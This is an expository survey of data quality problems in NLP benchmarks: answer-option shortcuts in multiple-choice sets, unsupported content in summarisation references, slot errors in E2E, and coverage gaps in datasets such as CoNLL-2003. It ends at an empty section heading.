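*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) argues that a good choices-only score does not necessarily indicate a fault in the data. The researchers gave 12 language models the answer options, but not the questions, for 1,000 items from each of MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Having the models write out their reasoning before answering significantly raised choices-only accuracy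 in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, but the written reasoning gave the researchers evidence of how the models chose.

Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum without the question, one model identified trees as the only renewable one, guessed that the question was "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and chose trees. In another case, a model picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. When the researchers sorted 180 such pieces of reasoning on ARC by strategy, shallow tricks like this were less common than recalling facts, ruling out false statements or guessing the question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it answered wrongly.

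Balepur and colleagues don't count it as a defect when a model infers the question from the answer options and then answers it, because the model is using the knowledge the item is meant to test. Their evidence has two weaknesses. First, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, although the reasoning they studied passed three checks, including one in which the models mentioned duplicate options that the researchers had planted. Second, the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen the items in training and remembered the questions.

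Inferring the missing question is also unlikely to explain all of Chandak and colleagues' results. After fine-tuning, DeBERTa, an older model with about 500 million parameters, did about as well as Qwen3-4B on HellaSwag, MMLU and the two-option TruthfulQA. A model that small probably did not infer many of the questions. The two studies are compatible because strong models can often infer the question when prompted, while fine-tuned models can learn how a dataset's correct options tend to look.

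### The two-part criterion in BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turned this distinction into a test for individual items. In its example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the can is correct. A model that chooses the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut to avoid the task. A model could also reach the same answer without a shortcut, by inferring that the question is about recycling because the other three options don't degrade.

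BenchMarker, a toolkit that uses language models as judges, therefore asks GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet to answer from the options and then guess the question. Another model compares the guess with the real question. An item has a shortcut if the models solve it without the question and the inferred question does not match the real one, with a majority vote of the three models deciding. The second condition removes most of the suspected items:

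| Dataset | Solved from options alone | Counted as having a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 88% | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 84% | 14% |
| TruthfulQA | 83% | 6% |
| ARC | 55% | 6% |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 52% | 23% |
| MMLU | 49% | 9% |
| SuperGPQA | 27% | 10% |

The criterion improves on the raw score, but it can err in both directions. It counts lucky guesses as shortcuts. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least two would be right 16% of the time. With two options, as in PIQA, this would happen half the time. Some of the items in the right-hand column may therefore have no clue.

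The criterion can also miss real clues, because options often reveal the topic of the question. In TruthfulQA, one false answer is "You grow watermelons in your stomach", which makes it easy to guess that the question is about swallowing watermelon seeds. A model might guess that and still choose the correct answer because of its wording. TruthfulQA's correct answers differ markedly in wording from its false ones, so the 6% figure for the dataset is probably too low.

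### The audit of 12 datasets

Balepur and colleagues ran BenchMarker on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 datasets. Besides shortcuts, it checks for items that appear online, which models may have memorised, and for breaches of 19 rules educators use to review exams. The rules require, for example, a single best answer, plausible distractors, options of similar length and numbers in ascending order.

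The researchers checked the judges against 8,042 human labels. The table shows the best judge for each task, excluding an older tool tuned to the student exams. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| What the judge decides | Human labels | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the item appears online | 229 | 71% | 0.44 |
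| Whether the inferred question differs from the real one | 271 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Whether an item in a research dataset breaks a given rule | 3,419 | 82% | 0.53 |
| Whether an item in a student exam breaks a given rule | 4,123 | 86% | 0.33 |

The last row overstates how well the judge performs, because few of the exam items break any given rule. A judge that never reported an error would agree with people 93% of the time. Online copies are easy to miss, because Google's search interface returned only some of the pages that people found by searching. When the judge did report a copy, it was right 86% of the time. These levels of agreement are high enough for comparing datasets, but too low to justify deleting individual items without reading them.

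The audit found copies of 47% of TruthfulQA items and 45% of MMLU items online. Writing errors were far more common. In education, reviewers consider an item unacceptable if it breaks two or more of the rules. By that standard, every HellaSwag item fails, as do at least 90% of items in six other datasets, most of them written by crowd workers. Datasets taken from student exams had lower failure rates, from 25% for SAT mathematics questions to 64% for MMLU.

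Ten language models averaged 75% on items with two or more writing errors and 83% on the rest. They scored about the same on items with and without shortcuts, so there is little sign that shortcuts inflated scores. Removing items with shortcuts, or items found online, did not change the models' ranking.

Removing items with two or more writing errors changed the ranking of models. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, GPT-5 fell from first to second and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. In random subsets of the same size, GPT-5 stayed first and Gemini rose only to second. Balepur and colleagues conclude that writing errors can change which model a user would choose. The evidence is suggestive at best, because only 0.3 percentage points separated the new top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for 7 of the 19 rules, so the filter may have removed items that were hard for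 Gemini in particular.

### What earlier repairs added

Balepur and colleagues also ran BenchMarker on corrected versions of two datasets. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder than MMLU, and the ten models' average accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. But the share of items with an implausible distractor rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and a model-written distractor is "does not change". These mean the same thing, so a model that solves the problem correctly still has to guess which option is marked as correct.

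Part of the increase comes from the rise in distractors from three to nine. Both rates rose less than threefold, so the new distractors may be no worse individually than the old ones. Second correct answers are still a problem, though, because one is enough to spoil an item.

GoldenSwag had mixed results too. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and fewer items had options of uneven length. But grammatical mismatches between the opening text and the options rose from 68% to 79%, possibly because a program did the filtering.

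Language models asked to fix the errors removed some but introduced others. The researchers gave three models TruthfulQA items and the errors that BenchMarker had found in them. The share of items with two or more errors fell from 97% to 64–68%, but 56–68% of the rewritten items had an error that the original did not.

### Surface clues in truthfulness benchmarks

TruthfulQA has already gone through one repair. After two researchers showed in 2025 that models could often find the correct option by looking for the odd one out, its makers released a version with one true and one false answer per question. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, tested the 790 pairs in that version for clues in the wording. They measured six features of each answer:

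- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negation words it contains
- how often it uses hedges such as "probably"
- how many words it has
- how long its words are on average
- how varied its vocabulary is

A simple classifier given only these six numbers distinguished true from false answers with 68.9% accuracy, against 50% by chance. Its AUC was 0.715, meaning it scored a randomly chosen true answer higher than a randomly chosen false one 71.5% of the time. Negation was the main clue. The word "no" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" occurs in 61 true answers and no false ones.

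This pattern comes partly from the subject. When a question is about a superstition that something dreadful will happen, the true answer is often that nothing will. Negation is therefore relevant to the meaning, as it is in inference data, but a model that always chose the negative answer would score well without any factual knowledge.

Namjoo and colleagues removed the clues by deleting pairs. Their procedure, Audit-Prune, gives each pair a score:

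b = Σ |β<sub>f</sub>| × |d<sub>f</sub>|

Here d<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the true and the false answer on feature f, in standard deviations, and β<sub>f</sub> is the weight the classifier gives that feature. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset average. A pair whose true answer has two negations and whose false answer has none therefore scores high. The program deletes the highest-scoring pair, retrains the classifier and repeats until the AUC is no higher than 0.53. It then restores any deleted pair that does not raise the AUC above 0.53.

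The cleaned set, TruthfulQA-476, keeps 476 pairs, and the classifier's accuracy on them is 52.2%. The rankings of 14 open models on the full and cleaned sets were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.915. Random subsets of the same size had an average correlation of 0.961 with the full set, and 8% of them had a lower correlation than the cleaned set, so the change in ranking could be due to chance.

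The cleaning had a clearer effect on systems trained on the data. The researchers had a language model write new pairs with the clues reversed, so that the false answer had the negation and the hedge. They checked these pairs against sources and kept 131. They then trained nine classifiers, each built on a different language model, to recognise true statements. Five did significantly better on the reversed pairs when trained on the cleaned set rather than the full one. The classifier built on Llama-3.2-3B, for example, improved from 26.7% to 45.0%, which is still below chance. None of the nine changed significantly on 131 ordinary factual questions.

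Deleting pairs also changed the mix of topics. Namjoo and colleagues describe the losses as broad, and each of the 37 categories kept at least one pair, but some lost far more than others. The cleaned set kept only 1 of 10 questions on politics, 3 of 16 on nutrition and 6 of 22 on superstitions, but all 11 in a category about location. It is therefore a weaker test of belief in superstitions, a good example of what TruthfulQA was built to measure.

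The clues were much stronger in HaluEval QA, a dataset for detecting invented answers, where the same six features gave an AUC of 0.973. This is mainly because the invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. HaluBench, a newer dataset, has the same problem because 10,000 of its 14,900 test items come from HaluEval QA. PIQA's AUC was only 0.509, but strong models solve 88% of its items from the options alone, so a low AUC rules out only the clues that the six features measure.

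### Choosing between free answers, rewriting and deletion

An item may need no repair if models solve it by working out the real question. For other items, the choice of repair depends first on whether the question makes sense without its options. If it does, and it has only one correct answer, the builder can remove all the clues in the options by removing the options themselves.

Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which the model being tested writes its own answer and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference answer. This is easier than judging correctness from scratch, because the second model doesn't need to be able to solve the problem. On hard mathematics questions, they measured how closely several grading methods agreed with a rule-based checker, using Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because models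 picked the right option for problems they could not solve without the options. A large model judging answers without a reference scored 0.72, and a very small model with the reference scored 0.97.

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions, recent models used as graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Removing the answer options changed the ranking of the tested models. It cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

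Many multiple-choice questions cannot be used without their options, either because they refer to them ("Which of the following is correct?") or because they have several good answers. Only 126 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions were suitable. For MMLU-Pro, a model first discarded more than half of the dataset, and human annotators then accepted 493 of a sample of 800. Law, psychology and history lost the most questions. Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving the matcher vague or multiple answers, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a check. A wrong answer key does as much harm without the options as with them.

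Rewriting suits a question that needs its options and has an identifiable clue in one or two of them. Balepur and colleagues (2025) describe a question asking which object best demonstrates a reaction that releases heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini chose the bottle. The entropy question can be fixed just by adding a unit after the zero. Because rewriting often introduced new errors, a person should check that each rewritten question has exactly one correct answer. The builder should then repeat the choices-only test, including the fine-tuned version.

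Deletion makes sense when a question is beyond repair, or when the dataset is large enough that removing items won't eliminate a topic. Filtering out the questions one model can answer from the options alone may not be enough, because a stronger model may answer some of the rest the same way. The builder should count the items in each category before and after deletion. If deletion would nearly empty a category, as it did with TruthfulQA's politics questions, it is better to keep those items and add new ones in which the clue points the other way, such as questions about surprising claims that are true.

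## Checking reference texts in generation datasets

A reference text can be accurate in one clause and wrong in the next, so a checker has to ask whether each statement follows from the input. The task determines what counts as a fault. A news summary may leave out most of the article but should not add to it, whereas a restaurant description is supposed to express every fact in the record.

### Marking a sample by hand

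The checker draws a random sample of inputs with their references and marks each statement in a reference as supported by the input, contradicted by it, or unsupported. In the XSum reference about Zac Goldsmith, his candidacy for mayor of London is supported and the year 2016 is unsupported. If the reference had called him the Labour candidate, the article would have contradicted it, because he was seeking the Conservative nomination.

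Maynez and colleagues checked the reference summaries of 500 articles from XSum's test split. After two pilot rounds, three annotators read each article and highlighted every span of the summary that the article did not support. They labelled a span extrinsic if it added information from outside the article and intrinsic if it misused information in the article. An intrinsic span can still be true. For example, "President Obama" is intrinsic if the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting the two.

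In 76.9% of the references, all three annotators agreed on at least one unsupported word. Extrinsic additions appeared in 73.1% of all references, and intrinsic faults in 7.4%. The count is conservative because it excludes anything that only one or two annotators marked. With 500 references, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. A sample of 100 would have an error of about 8 points, but would still reveal a problem this large.

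### Bullet points used as summaries

CNN/DailyMail's references began as bullet points that Hermann and colleagues turned into fill-in-the-blank questions. They discarded any question whose missing name did not occur in the article, which was a sensible check for reading comprehension because only the name had to be there. Nobody needed to check whether the article supported the rest of the bullet point until other researchers reused the whole text as a summary. Some references also contain stray material from the web pages, such as links or image captions.

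The structure of news articles also affects summarisation scores. Journalists put the most important information first, so a program that copies the first three sentences produces a fairly good summary without analysing the text. Testers score these sentences against the references and compare the result with a trained system's score. If the two are close, the system may have learned little more than where important information usually appears. Gehrmann and colleagues trace this positional bias to a 2001 collection of news articles, on which only one system significantly outperformed copying the opening. They also cite a 2018 experiment in which neural systems barely beat much simpler ones once the researchers controlled for position. They add that the bias may not matter much if a system will only summarise similar news.

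The same survey points out that raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) preferred the first three sentences of CNN/DailyMail articles to the references. The references' choppy bullet-point style probably does not explain this, because the researchers had told raters to give less weight to how smoothly the sentences ran.

Zhang and colleagues took 100 articles from each dataset and had three raters judge each summary of them. The table compares the references with the output of Pegasus, a summarisation system trained on each dataset's references, and of the instruction-tuned GPT-3, prompted without examples. Faithfulness is the share of summaries that raters judged faithful, and relevance is rated from 1 to 5.

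| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail relevance | XSum faithfulness | XSum relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| Pegasus | 0.97 | 4.38 | 0.57 | 3.85 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

The references came last on every measure. Pegasus's summaries were more faithful than the references it was trained on, but they were far less faithful on XSum than on CNN/DailyMail. Poor references are a likely cause, although XSum's one-sentence summaries also require more rewording, which creates more chances for mistakes.

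### XSum and XL-Sum compared

*XL-Sum* (Hasan, Bhattacharjee et al., 2021) collects a million BBC articles with summaries in 44 languages. Two annotators checked about 250 reference summaries in each of ten languages, along with samples from XSum and CNN/DailyMail. They first decided whether a summary conveyed what the article was about. If it did, they noted whether it conflicted with the article and whether it contained anything they could not infer from the article. A problem counted if either annotator reported it.

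By this measure, 71.7% of XSum references had unsupported content, close to the figure from Maynez and colleagues. The rate was 24.6% for CNN/DailyMail and 37.4% for the English part of XL-Sum. In the nine other languages, it ranged from 25.3% for Arabic to 42.9% for Spanish. Almost no reference in any dataset conflicted with its article.

XSum and the English part of XL-Sum both come from the BBC, so much of the difference may come from how their builders extracted the text. XSum's builders used the opening line of each article as the reference. Hasan and colleagues found that this line often contains the author's name or the date of the last update, so they looked instead for a bold paragraph near the top that summarised the story. They also kept image captions in the input, which adds text that could support the reference.

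A later check of XL-Sum was much less favourable. In *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*, Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2022) had three raters judge 100 items in each of 45 languages, counting two Chinese scripts separately. The raters considered only 31% of the references fully attributable to their articles and only 27% good summaries, meaning that they captured the important information accurately.

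The extra languages may explain part of the gap between the two checks. The raters also answered different questions. Hasan and colleagues asked separately about conflicts and additions, and only for references that had passed the first question. Aharoni and colleagues asked only whether the article supported everything in the reference. Neither difference seems large enough to explain a rise from about a third to more than two thirds. Anyone quoting a rate of unsupported content should also give the question the annotators answered.

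### Scaling up with a classifier

Hand-checking 500 references leaves more than 99% of XSum unchecked. Researchers can check more of them using natural language inference, with the article as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis. A classifier then estimates the probability that the article entails the reference.

Maynez and colleagues trained such a classifier on MultiNLI. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the annotators' judgements of faithfulness, while word-overlap scores reached at most 0.20. The improvement is clear, but a correlation of 0.43 is a weak basis for judging individual items. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, so a news article is a much longer premise than the classifier had seen in training.

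*The GEM Benchmark* (2021), a collection of text-generation tasks, includes a version of XSum filtered with a BERT classifier trained on the 500 references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. This version keeps only the items whose references the classifier gave a probability above 0.8 of being faithful. The filtering reduced the training split from 204,000 items to 23,000, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022).

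The filter kept 11% of the data, although the annotators had found 23% of references faithful. Even if every reference it kept is faithful, it discarded about half of the faithful ones. It was also trained on only about 115 faithful examples, so it may select for other traits those examples shared, such as wording close to the article's. A builder who uses such a filter should hand-check samples of both the kept and the discarded references.

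*Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2022) used an automatic detector to label the 10,832 XSum test references that had no human annotations, and deleted none of them.

Aharoni and colleagues applied the same idea to XL-Sum with a classifier trained on inference data in 15 languages. It classified 60% of the English training references as entailed, close to the 63% that Hasan and colleagues' annotators had found free of additions. The gap between classifier and annotators was wider in Spanish (35% and 57%) and Bengali (49% and 73%). The classifier's training data included Spanish but not Bengali, so some of its Bengali rejections may be mistakes. Still, the low human ratings suggest many of its rejections were right.

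They then trained one summarisation model on all the data, a second on only the references that the classifier had accepted, and a third on randomly chosen items, with the same number from each language as the filter had kept. For each model, they chose the version with the best overlap score on the development split. The next table gives the share of each model's summaries that the classifier labelled as entailed.

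| Training data | Summaries entailed by the article |
|---|---|
| All items | 64.4% |
| Random items, as many as the filter kept | 69.6% |
| Items that passed the filter | 72.2% |

Two thirds of the improvement also appeared when the researchers discarded items at random. One possible reason is that long training on these references makes a model less faithful. The model trained on all items did best on entailment after 3,600 training steps and best on overlap with the references after 15,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

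The same classifier filtered the data and scored the summaries, so the human ratings are better evidence. Filtering improved those ratings too, but by less than it improved the automatic scores. Raters found 44% of the summaries fully attributable when the model had trained on all the data and 46% when it had trained on filtered data. When the researchers instead chose the versions with the best entailment scores, the figures were 47% and 52%.

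### Slot errors in restaurant descriptions

Checking is easier when the input is a record, because the checker has a list of the facts that the text should contain. In E2E, the restaurant dataset, each fact is a slot with a value, such as an area with the value "riverside". The error rate that Dušek and colleagues used is called the slot error rate (SER):

SER = (added + missing + wrong values) / slots in the input

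Suppose a record has five slots: the name Cotto, the type coffee shop, English food, a price under £20 and a riverside location. The reference reads "Cotto is a coffee shop in the city centre that serves English food." It omits the price and gives the wrong area, so its SER is (0 + 1 + 1) / 5, or 40%. If it also described the place as family-friendly, the added fact would raise the SER to 60%.

Dušek and colleagues measured this across all of E2E with a script that looks for the wording of each slot and value. They tuned its patterns on 500 items from the development split. By the script's count, the slot error rate (SER) was 17.7% in the training split and 11.5% in the test split. An earlier manual assessment had found that about 40% of items had an omission or addition.

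For the Cotto reference above, the script would correct the record by changing the area to "city centre" and deleting the price. A program can do this, whereas changing the text to match the record requires writing good English. Because several workers had described the same place differently, the corrections turned 4,862 distinct training records into 8,362, even though the researchers had removed about a fifth of the training texts, whose corrected records also occurred in the test split.

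The script makes mistakes of its own. One worker wrote that Cotto had "a price range of £20", and the script deleted the price because it did not recognise the phrase. In the 200 corrected items the researchers checked by hand, the script's SER was 4.2%, about a quarter of the rate it had measured in the original data. It also misses anything that no slot covers, such as praise for the coffee.

Dušek and colleagues report that TGen's errors fell by "up to 97%", which is the best of several results. The table shows the output's SER after training on each version of the data. TGen normally writes several candidate descriptions, and a reranker picks the one that appears to match the record best.

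| System | Test data | Trained on original | Trained on cleaned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen | Original | 4.27% | 0.12% | 97% |
| TGen without reranker | Original | 15.94% | 0.97% | 94% |
| TGen | Cleaned | 4.05% | 0.87% | 79% |
| TGen without reranker | Cleaned | 10.31% | 1.72% | 83% |
| SC-LSTM | Original | 31.51% | 29.37% | 7% |
| SC-LSTM | Cleaned | 35.03% | 31.94% | 9% |

Cleaning the data helped TGen more than the reranker did. TGen made fewer errors when trained on clean data without the reranker than when trained on the original data with it. SC-LSTM hardly improved, so its errors must have had other causes. The researchers suspect that it could not handle the way E2E presents names and values.

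The script that cleaned the data also measured these errors, so its own mistakes could have gone unnoticed. The researchers therefore read 100 of TGen's outputs for each version of the training data. They found 22 omitted facts after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. The script had misjudged only 2 of the 400 outputs. It was more accurate on system output than on the workers' texts because systems use more predictable wording.

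Most of the benefit came from removing facts that the text didn't mention. Correcting only these omissions reduced TGen's SER on the original test split from 4.27% to 0.53%, while correcting only the additions reduced it to 3.09%. If a record lists seven facts and the matching text mentions five, a system can learn to leave facts out.

Other datasets have similar problems. Dušek and colleagues cite a set of paraphrases in which only 61% expressed exactly the intended facts. WikiBio, which pairs tables of facts about people with short biographies, has more serious problems. According to Gehrmann and colleagues, its references express fewer than half of the listed facts, and raters gave more than half of the references a low or very low score for faithfulness. The omissions matter less here than in E2E, because a short biography need not mention everything. The additions matter more, because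 a system trained on them may invent details about real people.

### Removing, correcting or marking faulty references

If a reference has several sentences and only one is unsupported, an editor can delete that sentence and keep the rest. This preserves the most data, but the remaining text has to make sense. In the CNN/DailyMail reference about the handbag, only the last sentence names Hermès, so deleting it would leave readers wondering whose bag it was. Deletion can't be used on XSum references because they have only one sentence.

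Removing the whole item is simpler and suits a dataset large enough to lose many items. XSum still has 23,000 training items after 89% were removed. XL-Sum's Scottish Gaelic section had only 1,313, and Aharoni and colleagues' filter left 557. Removal can also change the mix of topics, as it did with TruthfulQA.

Correcting the input worked for E2E because the task is only to put a record into words. The correction makes the input agree with the text, even if the text is false. Changing a birth date in WikiBio to match a mistaken biography would copy the error into the table. For news, correcting the input would mean adding sentences the journalist never wrote to the article.

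A fourth option is to keep every item and mark the faulty ones. Aharoni and colleagues put a marker before each training article to show whether the classifier had labelled its reference as entailed. When the model summarised new articles, they always gave it the marker for entailed summaries. When they chose model versions by overlap score, raters found 49% of this model's summaries fully attributable, compared with 46% for the filtered model. When they chose by entailment score, the filtered model did better, with 52% against 47%. Marking is therefore a reasonable choice for small datasets, where losing items does more harm.

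New references avoid these compromises but are expensive if people write them. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, a tiny fraction of either dataset. *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025) describes a Norwegian news dataset whose summaries people wrote from scratch, partly because earlier Norwegian work relied on machine translations of datasets such as CNN/DailyMail. A language model can write hundreds of references in a few hours, according to *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*. But overlap scores may then favour systems that write like that model.

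### Unsupported content that is true

Much of the content that these checks flag as unsupported is harmless to a human reader. Hasan and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the references that added information supplied details such as a first name, a job title or the full form of an acronym. One reference included "President-elect Joe Biden" when his first name was not in the article. Deleting such a reference removes a good summary by a professional journalist.

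The objection is weaker when the references serve as training data. A journalist who adds the year of an election knows the year, but a system trained on that sentence may learn to add one whether or not it has the information. Maynez and colleagues tested four systems trained on XSum and found that more than 90% of the systems' extrinsic additions were wrong. Those systems date from 2020 or earlier, and later models have far more background knowledge. Even among those four, the system pretrained on the largest amount of general text made the largest number of true additions.

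The researchers in that study presumed that the additions in the references were true, because BBC journalists had written them, and did not check. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) describes a procedure that could be used to check them. Its annotators examined each name, date or similar detail in 800 summaries that the model BART had written for XSum articles, and searched online for any detail that the article did not support. If they found no evidence either way, they labelled the detail non-factual. Doing the same for references would separate background knowledge from mistakes, although an obscure true detail might be labelled non-factual.

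Checking only against the source can also reverse the ranking of human references and model summaries. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, split summaries into claims and measured the share that automatic checkers could verify. One of their datasets, SciNews, pairs research papers with accounts for the general public. When the checkers could use only the paper, they verified 69% of the claims in the human references and an average of 74% of those in summaries by five language models. When they could also search the web, the human references scored higher. On four other datasets, the human references scored about 6 points higher than the models even without the web.

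The researchers invited the models to explain technical terms in SciNews, but told them not to add anything in the other four datasets. Whether a true addition is a fault therefore depends on the task's guidelines. XSum has no such guidelines, because its journalists were not writing summaries for a dataset, so its users have to choose a rule themselves. A rule against all additions makes sense if a system must never go beyond its source. If background information is welcome, the checker should verify the additions and delete only those that are false or cannot be confirmed.

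### Current use and comparison with model output

Researchers still use the original references, despite a call to retire CNN/DailyMail. *SWI* (2025) tests a prompting method on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and XL-Sum. *Controllable Abstraction in Summary Generation for Large Language Models via Prompt Engineering* (2025) calls CNN/DailyMail a "reliable benchmark" and describes its references as human-written summaries. People wrote these references, but as bullet points to accompany an article.

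*Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (August 2026) uses CNN/DailyMail and XSum as standard benchmarks, after removing duplicates, empty texts, articles shorter than 10 tokens (words or parts of words) and summaries shorter than 3. None of these steps would catch a fluent summary sentence that the article does not support.

Low-quality references can make a better system score worse on overlap metrics. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), 20 annotators compared summaries from a new method and an ordinary one for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They preferred the new method in 61 cases and the ordinary one in 26, although the new method's summaries overlapped less with the references.

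Whether models now write better summaries than people depends largely on which human summaries they are compared with. In Zhang and colleagues' study, raters scored the instruction-tuned GPT-3 well above the original references but about equal to the freelance writers. Some raters consistently preferred the model, and others the writers. In *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents and typically gave the models higher scores than the human writers.

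Liu and colleagues found the opposite in 2026 with stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their five datasets covered Chinese fiction, popular science, news, recorded talks and European Union law. Raters placed the human reference above any given model's summary 66% to 90% of the time. The references scored higher for information and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher for coherence. On SciNews, the references' lead in information was three times as large for the longest third of the papers as for the shortest third. They also commissioned new summaries that the models could not have seen in training, and these beat the models by a wider margin than the original references did.

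## Checking coverage and rare cases

To find out what is missing from a dataset, a checker has to compare it with something outside it. Reading references or testing answer options can only reveal faults in the items the dataset contains.

### How to audit coverage

The auditor first states the population that the task is meant to cover, such as English news or the questions people ask about climate change. The auditor then sorts the items, or a random sample of them, by type, counts each type, and compares the counts with that population. Next, the auditor reports a separate score for each type, because a system may do badly even on a type that is well represented. If a type has too few items for a reliable score, the auditor collects more.

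Builders are often vague about the population their dataset should represent. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) uses records of real chatbot conversations to define it, and compares the questions people asked with those in climate benchmarks. The benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users want broader, more practical knowledge and structured explanations. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of the public, but their questions are still better evidence of what people ask than a builder's guess.

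Choosing which types of input to check takes knowledge of the task, because an obvious type may not matter. *Automatic Construction of Evaluation Suites for Natural Language Generation Datasets* (Mille, Dhole and colleagues, 2021) divided several test sets by input size. In WebNLG, where systems put lists of facts into words, scores on a learned measure of similarity to the reference texts fell steadily as the number of facts rose from one to seven. In a dataset of Czech restaurant descriptions, size had no consistent effect. Sorting the Czech items did show that every restaurant name and address in the test set also occurs in the training data, so the dataset cannot be used to test how a system handles a new restaurant.

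*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) automates the sorting. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into separate features, many of them corresponding to a recognisable concept. Features that a benchmark's items seldom activate may indicate coverage gaps. In a collection of chatbot conversations, step-by-step mathematics was among the best-covered concepts, and inappropriate requests that the assistant should reject were among the worst-covered. The method is quick but likely to miss a kind of language that the model barely represents.

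### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose a kind of input occurs once in every 1,000 inputs. The probability that a random test set of n items contains no example of it is 0.999<sup>n</sup>. For 500 items this is 0.61, so about three in five test sets of that size could not be used to measure how a system handles this kind of input. A test set needs about 3,000 items to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

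If a type of input occurs once in a thousand, a system that always fails on it loses a tenth of a percentage point on average. If a 500-item test set happens to contain one example, the loss is 0.2 points. Nobody would notice that, because the margin of error for a score of 90% on that test set is about 2.6 points either way.

Rare cases can add up to a substantial share of what a system receives. For example, 100 kinds of input that each occur once in 1,000 inputs together make up a tenth of the total. A random 500-item test set would contain about 39 of these kinds, mostly with one example each. The average score would reflect failures on rare inputs as a whole, but one example per kind is too few to show which kinds the system cannot handle.

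Enlarging a random test set is a slow way to fix this, since it would take about 200,000 items to get 200 examples of one such input. Searching for the 200 examples directly takes much less work. If a system gets 80% of them right, the margin of error is about 5.5 points, compared with about 18 points for 20 examples. Mille and colleagues found that some of their subgroups were too small to compare at all.

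### Document types in CoNLL-2003

CoNLL-2003 is a dataset for named entity recognition, in which a system finds the names in a text and labels each as a person, an organisation, a location or something else. Its English test set has 231 Reuters news documents from 1996, and researchers had long complained that it contained too much sport. In *CoNLL#*, Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (2024) measured this by giving every test document a subject label and a format label. They found 101 documents about sport, 67 about the economy and 63 about world events. The formats included data reports, which consist of a title and strings taken from a table, such as football scores or commodity prices, and hybrid documents, which combine a table with ordinary text.

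They then scored three strong systems on each type using F1, which combines the share of real names a system finds with the share of its answers that are right. LUKE, the best of the three, scored 94.4 overall. The table shows its scores by type, with the number of documents in parentheses.

| Format | Sport | World events | Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text article | 94.6 (31) | 94.7 (63) | 91.0 (45) |
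| Data report | 95.5 (59) | none | 75.4 (14) |
| Hybrid | 99.3 (11) | none | 97.4 (8) |

The weak spot was economic data reports, where the other two systems scored 74.5 and 85.0. The scores for either label alone would not have shown this. LUKE scored 94.3 on all data reports, because most of them are about sport, and 89.2 on all economic documents.

After Rueda and colleagues corrected the gold labels in the test set, LUKE's overall score rose to 97.1, but its score on economic data reports rose only to 76.7. Faulty labels therefore do not explain the low score on these reports. Many names in them are hard to classify because a table gives little context. "Algoa Day" is a ship, and "Manitoba" in a list of pig prices is short for the organisation Manitoba Pork, though all three systems labelled it as a location. The systems also mistook capitalised goods such as "Maize (Flint)" for names.

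Fourteen documents are a small sample, especially as the same name may recur within a document and cause the same mistake each time. Scores on so few documents can be unstable. On the eight hybrid economic documents, LUKE scored 97.4 and another system scored 77.3. The weakness on data reports is more credible because all three systems share it. Rueda and colleagues labelled only the test documents, so we can't tell from their counts whether economic tables are also scarce in the training data. An auditor should count the economic tables in the training data before judging whether more training examples would help.

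### Train destinations in MultiWOZ

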